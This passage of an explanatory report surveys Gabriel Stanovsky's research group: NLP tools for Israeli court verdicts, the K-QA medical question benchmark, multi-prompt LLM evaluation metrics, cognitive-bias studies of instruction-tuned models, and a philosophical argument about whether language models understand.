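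Wenger and colleagues compared hand-written rules with two standard machine learning methods, a random forest and a support vector machine. The rules give a sentence points for verbs such as "sentencing" or "imposing" in the present tense. They subtract points for words that express a request and for the slashes and brackets that mark a reference to another case. A second set of rules finds the number. If a sentence has three numbers and one is the sum of the others, such as 48, 30 and 18, the program looks for the part that is actual imprisonment.

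The rules did best. They picked the right sentence in 68 percent of cases, and their prison terms were off by five months on average, compared with 11.6 months for the random forest and 10 for the support vector machine. The learned methods had only 100 annotated cases. Most of the rules' errors came from picking up an earlier case (46 percent) or a suspended term (36 percent).

The program put the median prison term at three years across the whole collection, but the median was 15 months in the 100 cases that people had checked. The sample may be unusual, or the program may be returning terms from other cases and missing defendants who received no prison time. The three-year figure is therefore too uncertain to settle the argument about leniency, especially as it combines offences with very different maximum penalties.

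A second project examined how judges write about the people who testify. For *The Perfect Victim*, Habba, Keydar and colleagues (2023) gathered 855 verdicts in sexual assault cases from 1990 to 2021 (the description of the data gives 1988 as the first year) to see whether the judges' reasoning echoed "rape myths". These are false beliefs that deny, downplay or justify sexual violence, such as the belief that false accusations are common.

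They first drew up eight labels for a judge's view of the complainant's testimony, ranging from clear and authentic, through credible because of outside support or credible with some problems, to inconsistent or vengeful. They adapted SPIKE, a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, to Hebrew to find the relevant sentences. SPIKE matches grammatical structure, so one query can find many wordings of "the complainant's testimony was reliable". Nineteen queries found at least one sentence in 67 percent of the verdicts. About 30 percent of the sentences annotators checked were irrelevant, often because the judge was reporting what the prosecution or defence had argued.

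The team then trained AlephBERT, a Hebrew language model, to assign the labels. With the labels merged into broader groups, the model was right 76.8 percent of the time, while individual annotators matched the majority view 72.8 percent of the time. With all eight labels, the figures were 63.7 and 54.4 percent. Habba and colleagues conclude that the model does as well as people, but the test was tiny. It drew on the 25 sentences that all five annotators had labelled and kept only those on which they largely agreed. Each sentence therefore counts for at least four percentage points, and the sentences kept are presumably the easier ones.

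The model's mistakes show that it relied on literal wording. It recorded a finding against the complainant from a sentence meaning that nothing in the claims made the complainant's testimony "not credible". About 15 percent of its errors involved such double negatives. Replacing "version" with "testimony" in another sentence changed its answer.

The legal findings rest mainly on the sentences people labelled. In most of these, judges found the complainant credible. But in 9 percent of all the labelled sentences, the stated reason was that the complainant did not seem vengeful or was not making a false allegation. Habba and colleagues see the myth of the false accuser even in these favourable remarks. That is reasonable, but a judge may also mention revenge because the defence raised it, and the labels do not distinguish between these explanations. The verdicts also cover only a selected group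 of cases, since more than 60 percent of sexual assault cases that reach court end in a plea bargain.

### Real questions from patients

Many medical tests for language models use multiple-choice exam questions, which are tidier than the questions patients write. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 1,212 questions that people asked on K Health, an online clinic. One person wanted medicine for a cold sore and an ulcer "that is killing me". Stanovsky's five co-authors all worked for the company. The team filtered the clinic's conversations down to about 26,000 questions, and medical professionals then selected those that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history.

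Physicians wrote answers to 201 of the questions, which took about 400 hours. Other physicians split the answers into 1,589 short statements, with GPT-4 suggesting the splits. They marked 892 statements as "Must Have", meaning an answer without them would be medically inadequate, and the other 697 as "Nice to Have".

Scoring uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ido Dagan, Stanovsky's doctoral adviser, had helped to set up an early competition on the problem in 2005. For a model's answer P and the full set of statements S, the two measures are:

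- Comprehensiveness = |{x in Must Have : P implies x}| / |Must Have|
- Hallucination rate = |{x in S : P contradicts x}|

Comprehensiveness is the share of essential statements that an answer covers, and the hallucination rate is the number of contradictions. One model wrote that there were no known major interactions between Buspar, an anxiety drug, and Zoloft, an antidepressant. The physician had warned that combining them may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, so the model's answer scored zero for comprehensiveness and one for hallucination.

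The table's second column is average comprehensiveness in percent, and the third is the number of contradictions per 100 questions. "Examples" means the prompt included three sample answers, and "retrieval" means the model first received passages from public medical websites.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-3.5, examples and retrieval | 62.9 | 15.4 |
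| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4, examples | 67.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4, examples and retrieval | 65.2 | 24.4 |

MedAlpaca did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically for medicine. The sample answers helped GPT-4 cover more of what the doctors considered essential, but also lengthened its answers from 63 words to 133. Retrieval cut contradictions sharply for GPT-3.5 but hardly at all for GPT-4. Manes and colleagues also conclude that the larger GPT model contradicts doctors more often, which holds in three of their four settings but not when the models saw only the question.

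GPT-4 scored the answers, including its own. On a sample of 402 statements, it agreed with the majority of three physicians 83.0 percent of the time, about as often as two physicians agreed with each other (83.2 percent). A more serious problem is that the hallucination rate counts only contradictions of something the physician wrote, so a model can invent a dangerous dose without penalty if the reference answer does not mention doses. An empty answer gets a perfect score on this measure. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the benchmark is now more useful for its method than for its ranking of models.

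### From a question to a table

The sentencing project needed rules written for one type of document. *ScheMatiQ* (Levy, Habba and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general tool. The user supplies a research question and a set of documents, and an LLM produces a table. Stanovsky is the last of the paper's six authors, according to Habba's ACL Anthology page. The tool continues his work on information extraction, except that here the LLM drafts the schema and the user corrects it.

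The program first decides what each row should represent. For example, a question about whether judges appointed by different presidents rule differently needs one row per judge, while a question about rulings needs one row per case. The program then reads the documents in batches and proposes columns until it finds no new ones to add. Finally, it fills in the cells and must attach a supporting passage to each value. Users can edit the results at every step.

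The team tested ScheMatiQ against two datasets that experts had compiled by hand, one on 89 US court decisions about immigration and one on 96 papers about signals that direct proteins out of the cell nucleus. It proposed all but two of the experts' columns, plus new ones that experts rated 3.6 out of 5 for relevance in law and 4.2 in biology. It found 87 percent of the proteins and 97.5 percent of the judges, not counting Supreme Court justices whom the documents do not name.

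Most of the values the program filled in were right. For how a judge voted, precision was 99.2 percent, but recall was lower, at 91.6 percent, because the program tended to leave a cell blank when the text was unclear. It did worst on the organism a protein came from, with 70.9 percent precision, though many of those errors were differences in naming, such as "Mouse" for "Mus musculus". It also exposed a mistake in the human data, a decision dated 3035. Processing 100 documents cost about one dollar. The program is still weak on documents that discuss many judges or proteins, which also take people the longest to annotate.

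In 2024, Lior, Yoav Goldberg and Stanovsky developed a method for finding the typical structure of documents in a collection, such as legal or financial files, even when their headings differ. They tested it in English and Hebrew, according to the ACL Anthology. Dahan, Kidron and Stanovsky (2026) addressed the shortage of data for training programs to summarise text in less-studied languages by collecting the front-page teasers in which newspaper editors summarised their own articles. They applied this method to a historical Hebrew newspaper.

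### Honours, grants and community roles

On a list of publications, Stanovsky marks five papers with honours:

- *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, the WinoMT paper, received a best-paper nomination at ACL 2019, which Stanovsky says went to the top 1 percent of submissions.
- *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* won best paper at MRQA 2019, a workshop on machine reading.
- *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations* received an honourable mention for best paper at CoNLL 2019.
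- *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer*, about how training in some languages helps a model with others, won an outstanding paper award at NAACL 2022.
- *WinoGAViL*, a test of models that combine images and text, built from a word-association game, was a featured presentation at NeurIPS 2022.

Steigman's 2025 announcement of the Krill Prize for scientific excellence includes Stanovsky among the Hebrew University's recipients.

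The Hebrew University's Center for Interdisciplinary Data Science Research funded both court projects. The Allen Institute for AI gave research gifts for the sentencing and Akkadian work. Stanovsky had been a postdoc there and still listed it as a second affiliation in 2023. Google.org and a Google Cloud credit programme supported ScheMatiQ.

According to dblp, Stanovsky co-edited the proceedings of SemEval-2022, a workshop that runs shared competitions in language analysis. In 2025, Stanovsky, Habba and Itzhak helped edit the proceedings of GEM, a workshop on evaluating generated text. Stanovsky also co-taught a tutorial on evaluating language models at the LREC-COLING conference in 2024.

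## What has Stanovsky shown about testing language models, and do they understand?

Stanovsky's earlier tests, such as the Open IE benchmark and WinoMT, were for programs that do one task. An LLM can do many tasks, and its prompt, the text a user gives it, specifies which one to do. The same instruction can be worded in many ways, but well-known benchmarks such as BIG-bench and HELM used a single wording for each task. Since 2024 Stanovsky's group has argued for multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model on many wordings of the same task.

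### Scores on many wordings

For *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) first needed many instructions that meant the same thing. They took ten tasks from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without the letter "l", and 15 from BIG-bench Hard, on which models had scored below the average person. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new versions of each instruction in three ways: rephrasing the original directly, describing the task and writing instructions from the description, or doing the latter in separate steps with sample inputs and outputs to work from.

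A member of the group read all of the roughly 5,000 versions and kept about 4,400, accepting 90 percent for LMENTRY and 84 percent for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of them, and both readers accepted more than 85 percent. To rule out that models had seen some wordings in training, the team added 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, for which other researchers had written 7 to 12 instructions by hand after the models' training had ended. The team scored about 6.5 million answers in total on 39 tasks. The main study tested 16 open models, and a smaller one tested four from OpenAI.

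Small changes to an instruction could change scores greatly. Nous-Hermes succeeded 4 percent of the time when the instruction "Create a word that does not include the letter" ended in a full stop, and 65 percent of the time when it ended in a colon. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46 points, so no single wording could have been fair to both.

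To see whether rankings also changed, Mizrahi and colleagues treated each wording as a judge that ranks the models, and measured the judges' agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of wordings, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every wording produces the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The range for the hand-written instructions was similarly wide, from 0.32 to 0.91.

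In one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one wording and ninth under another. Such pairs of wordings are the most extreme of thousands, and each score is based on only 100 test items, so chance can move it by several points. W is better evidence because it uses all the wordings, although sampling noise also lowers it somewhat.

### Three ways to combine the scores

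Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. If ε(i) is a model's score between 0 and 1 with wording i, and I is the set of wordings, their three metrics are:

- Maximum performance, MaxP = max ε(i). This suits a developer who is building one product around a fixed prompt and can search for the best wording.
- Average performance, AvgP = (1/|I|) · Σ ε(i). This suits the makers of a new LLM, who want to report how well it copes with different wordings.
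- Combined performance score, CPS = Sat · MaxP, where Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP). This suits someone choosing a model for a service with many uses, such as a chatbot, which has to be both capable and steady.

Two invented models on four wordings show how the choice matters.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | MaxP | AvgP | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
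| Model B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Model A would be well ahead on a benchmark that happened to use wording 1, and it is also well ahead on MaxP. Model B wins on the average and on the combined score. Model A's Sat is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, so its combined score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, while Model B's Sat is 0.95. Model A ranks first on one wording and Model B on three, so W is only 0.25.

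Real models behaved like Model A. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest MaxP, 0.74, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15. In 72.5 percent of cases, the OpenAI models did better with the benchmark's own instructions than with the average paraphrase.

Trying more wordings can raise MaxP but never lower it, and some of the increase will be luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning prompt on fresh test items. These metrics don't require filtering the paraphrases by hand, because models ranked almost identically with the faulty ones left in. This makes the method much less work for others to adopt.

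### How many prompts are enough?

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five features of multiple-choice prompts at once: the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions), the labels on the options, such as letters or Roman numerals (6), the marks separating the options (7), the order of the options (6), and whether the prompt included five worked examples or none (2). Together these give 6,552 versions of each question. With 7,800 questions and five models of up to eight billion parameters, the dataset contains more than 250 million prompts and answers. Creating it on rented computers would cost over $25,000, so the group published it for others to use.

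Changing the phrasing alone moved the accuracy of one model, Mistral, by eight points when the other four features were averaged out. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1 to 99 percent. But at least one of the six answer orders always puts the correct option first, so a model that tends to pick the first option could produce much of that range.

Worked examples (few-shot examples) consistently narrowed the spread of scores but did not remove it, and they hardly helped on questions about law or social situations. Habba and colleagues also found that a developer with a limited budget should choose the best phrasing, the best labels and so on separately, which worked better than picking the best complete prompt seen so far until the number of samples reached tens of millions. A model got some questions wrong in every version, which shows what it cannot do more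 clearly than a single failure would.

Few researchers can run thousands of versions of every question. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, propose a way to work out how many are necessary. They treat a model's score as a random quantity that depends on which prompt someone happens to draw, and estimate its mean and variance. A sample S′ of n prompts is reliable if, for both quantities,

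P(|μ(S′) − μ(S)| > ε) < δ,

where S is the set of all prompts with the same meaning. Lior and colleagues suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so that the estimate is within one percentage point of the truth at least nine times out of ten. Since nobody can list every possible prompt, they run one fairly cheap model on 100 prompts and treat the result as the truth. They then draw smaller samples from the 100 and look for the smallest size that meets the condition. The evaluators test all the other models on that many prompts.

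The number of prompts needed depends on how much the model's scores vary. By the standard formula for the error of an average, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of two points needs about 11 prompts to meet this condition for the mean, and one with a standard deviation of seven points needs about 133. The recipe could not return 133, because its reference set stops at 100. The margin of 0.01 is also too wide to be of much use for the variance, which never exceeded 0.0051 in the group's own results.

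Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on three benchmarks. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was about three points or less, far below the swings seen in 2024. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three of the five models had averages within a point of each other, so any of them could rank first depending on the choice of prompt. The group has also released PromptSuite, a program that generates prompt variations automatically.

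### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording that earlier researchers, including Mizrahi and colleagues, reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt wordings for each. They scored the models with the older methods, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to each option or extract its answer with fixed rules. They also had an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each question and judge whether the model's response meant the same as the correct answer.

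The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 28 points with the older scoring to half a point with the judge. The table shows the average correlation between model rankings from different wordings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods, and the last row covers all seven.

| Benchmark | Older scoring | LLM judge |
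|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is the exception because its scoring program detects when two differently written formulas are equal. Careful rules worked as well as a judge there, which supports the objection.

The objection especially weakens the 2024 results. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks, so some of the failures they counted may have been correct answers in an unexpected format. It applies less directly to DOVE, where the program picked the option closest in meaning to the model's response. Accuracy still varied by more than ten points. But the models tested in DOVE were small, and matching by similarity also produces errors.

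Hua and colleagues' own data also show some real sensitivity to wording. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, the wording decided whether the model got the question right. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the share was 48 percent. Wording can therefore matter to a person asking one question even when average accuracy stays steady, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

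Better scoring therefore removes many of the largest swings, so evaluators should fix scoring first. They still need several wordings to compare models whose scores are only a point or two apart.

### Human-like biases

A change of wording can also affect people's choices, and psychologists have studied such effects for decades. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested LLMs for three of them:

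- The decoy effect: a shopper is choosing between a cheap phone and a better, dearer one. Adding a third phone that is worse than the dearer one in every respect makes the dearer one more attractive, although nobody wants the third.
- The certainty effect: people may prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The second choice gives up $200 in expected value.
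- Belief bias: people accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, since the transparent gems might all be something else.

Each test has a control version without the tempting element. For belief bias, the control replaces diamonds and gems with made-up words such as "zint" and "thade". The bias score is the share of answers that pick the target option in the tempting version, minus the share that pick it in the control. If a model picks the target 90 percent of the time with a decoy and 70 percent without, it scores 0.20. A negative score means the model's answers shift in the opposite direction from people's.

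The table gives scores before and after further training, which was instruction tuning for T5 and Mistral. The final GPT-3 model also had reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training.

| Bias | GPT-3 (DaVinci → DaVinci-003) | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
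| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy, target is cheaper | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy, target is dearer | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Most scores rose, most clearly for belief bias. Flan-T5's score in the last row fell because the model almost always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, so adding one could not raise the score. The team could test only the finished version of GPT-4. It had a lower certainty score than DaVinci-003 in a comparable test (0.20 against 0.43) but the strongest decoy effect (0.38).

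A low bias score does not show that the original models reasoned well. DaVinci nearly always picked the last option in the decoy test, whatever it was, and a decoy cannot influence a model that ignores the content of the options. On the logic questions, the GPT-3 models became both more accurate and more biased. Instruction tuning may have created the biases, or it may have made the models capable enough to show biases they already had.

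Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these explanations. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which they call cross-tuning. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. The bias scores should be similar among models with the same instruction data if that data causes the biases, or among models with the same pretraining if pretraining does.

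The models' biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. On a standard measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Even 0.104 indicates loose groups, so the biases also varied a good deal for other reasons. Versions of Llama2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two instruction datasets showed the same pattern.

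The two papers are compatible. On valid arguments, both base models showed almost no belief bias. Instruction tuning moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to −0.32, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their base model. Instruction tuning therefore makes the bias visible, but something earlier determines its direction. This may not be the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design.

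Itzhak and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining than during later alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people want. They acknowledge an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, among other funding, but don't say who received it.

### Do zombies understand?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model that passes tests understands anything. In *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), Stanovsky and his Hebrew University colleague Ariel Goldstein argue that the two sides mean different things by "understand". Their argument adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences, so it would cry out after stepping on a nail but feel nothing.

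Their version is a chatbot called Z. It runs on ordinary hardware and only does mathematics on its input, and anyone can inspect its code and training data. It excels on every existing language test and on every test that anyone will ever devise, apparently without any experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands, and offer a definition for each answer:

- Functional understanding: a model understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert.
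- Conscious understanding: a model understands a task if it meets the first condition and is also conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that model.

People who say yes to Z should keep building harder tests. Goldstein and Stanovsky think the field has done this for 70 years. Chess was a test of machine intelligence until programs beat everyone, and then researchers moved to Go. They see the same pattern in natural language inference (the task used to score K-QA), where fewer teams submitted models once scores reached their ceiling. People who say no should look to neuroscience, which studies the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky place the philosopher John Searle in this second group. In Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and Searle later described this as an argument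 about consciousness.

They do not say which definition is right. The first also leaves open how to judge a model that matches an expert under one wording of a task but fails under another, which is a practical concern given the group's other work.

One objection is that understanding depends on how Z works inside, not on consciousness. If Z just looked up its replies in a gigantic table, many people would deny that it understood, however good the replies were. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that such a Z is impossible. Language allows infinitely many meaningful texts and a physical table holds finitely many, so the table would fail on some text, but Z by definition can handle any text that a human can.

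This reply is weaker than it looks, because people cannot handle texts of unlimited length either, and Z only has to match people. A finite table could cover every conversation that fits into a human lifetime. That table would be far too large to build, so the reply holds for real machines. But it does not show that internal workings are irrelevant to what "understanding" means, and someone who cares about them may want a third definition.

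### Puzzles about what others know

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, examined a narrower, testable question: whether models solve logic puzzles by working through them or by recognising a familiar type. They used puzzles like Muddy Children, in which some children have mud on their foreheads and each can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows their own state. With two children, one of them muddy, the muddy child sees a clean face and knows at once that they are muddy. The other hears this and concludes that their own forehead is clean.

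The usual puzzle has a shortcut. A child who sees k muddy foreheads, and hears nobody claim to know in the first k rounds, must be muddy. A model that has learned this pattern can solve the puzzle without tracking what anyone knows. Gabay and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with the same logic, such as one about gymnasts who know everyone's results but their own. They also made versions in which each character sees only a random selection of the others, so the shortcut fails. They made 100 puzzles for each combination of seven stories and two kinds of visibility, or 1,400 in total.

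They tested nine models. Most of those that could solve the original puzzle also did well on the new stories, which contradicts earlier findings that superficial changes hurt models' performance. All did much worse when visibility was partial. Under partial visibility, GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classic ones, perhaps because recognizing a famous puzzle led it to use the wrong method.

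Gabay and colleagues infer that the models have limited ability to reason about knowledge and rely on familiar patterns. But the partial-view puzzles are also harder because a solver must track many possible situations, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the models lack the ability or have it but were overloaded. The prompts also shared one basic structure, and the program read only the first line of each answer, so the scoring problems that Hua and colleagues describe could affect these results.
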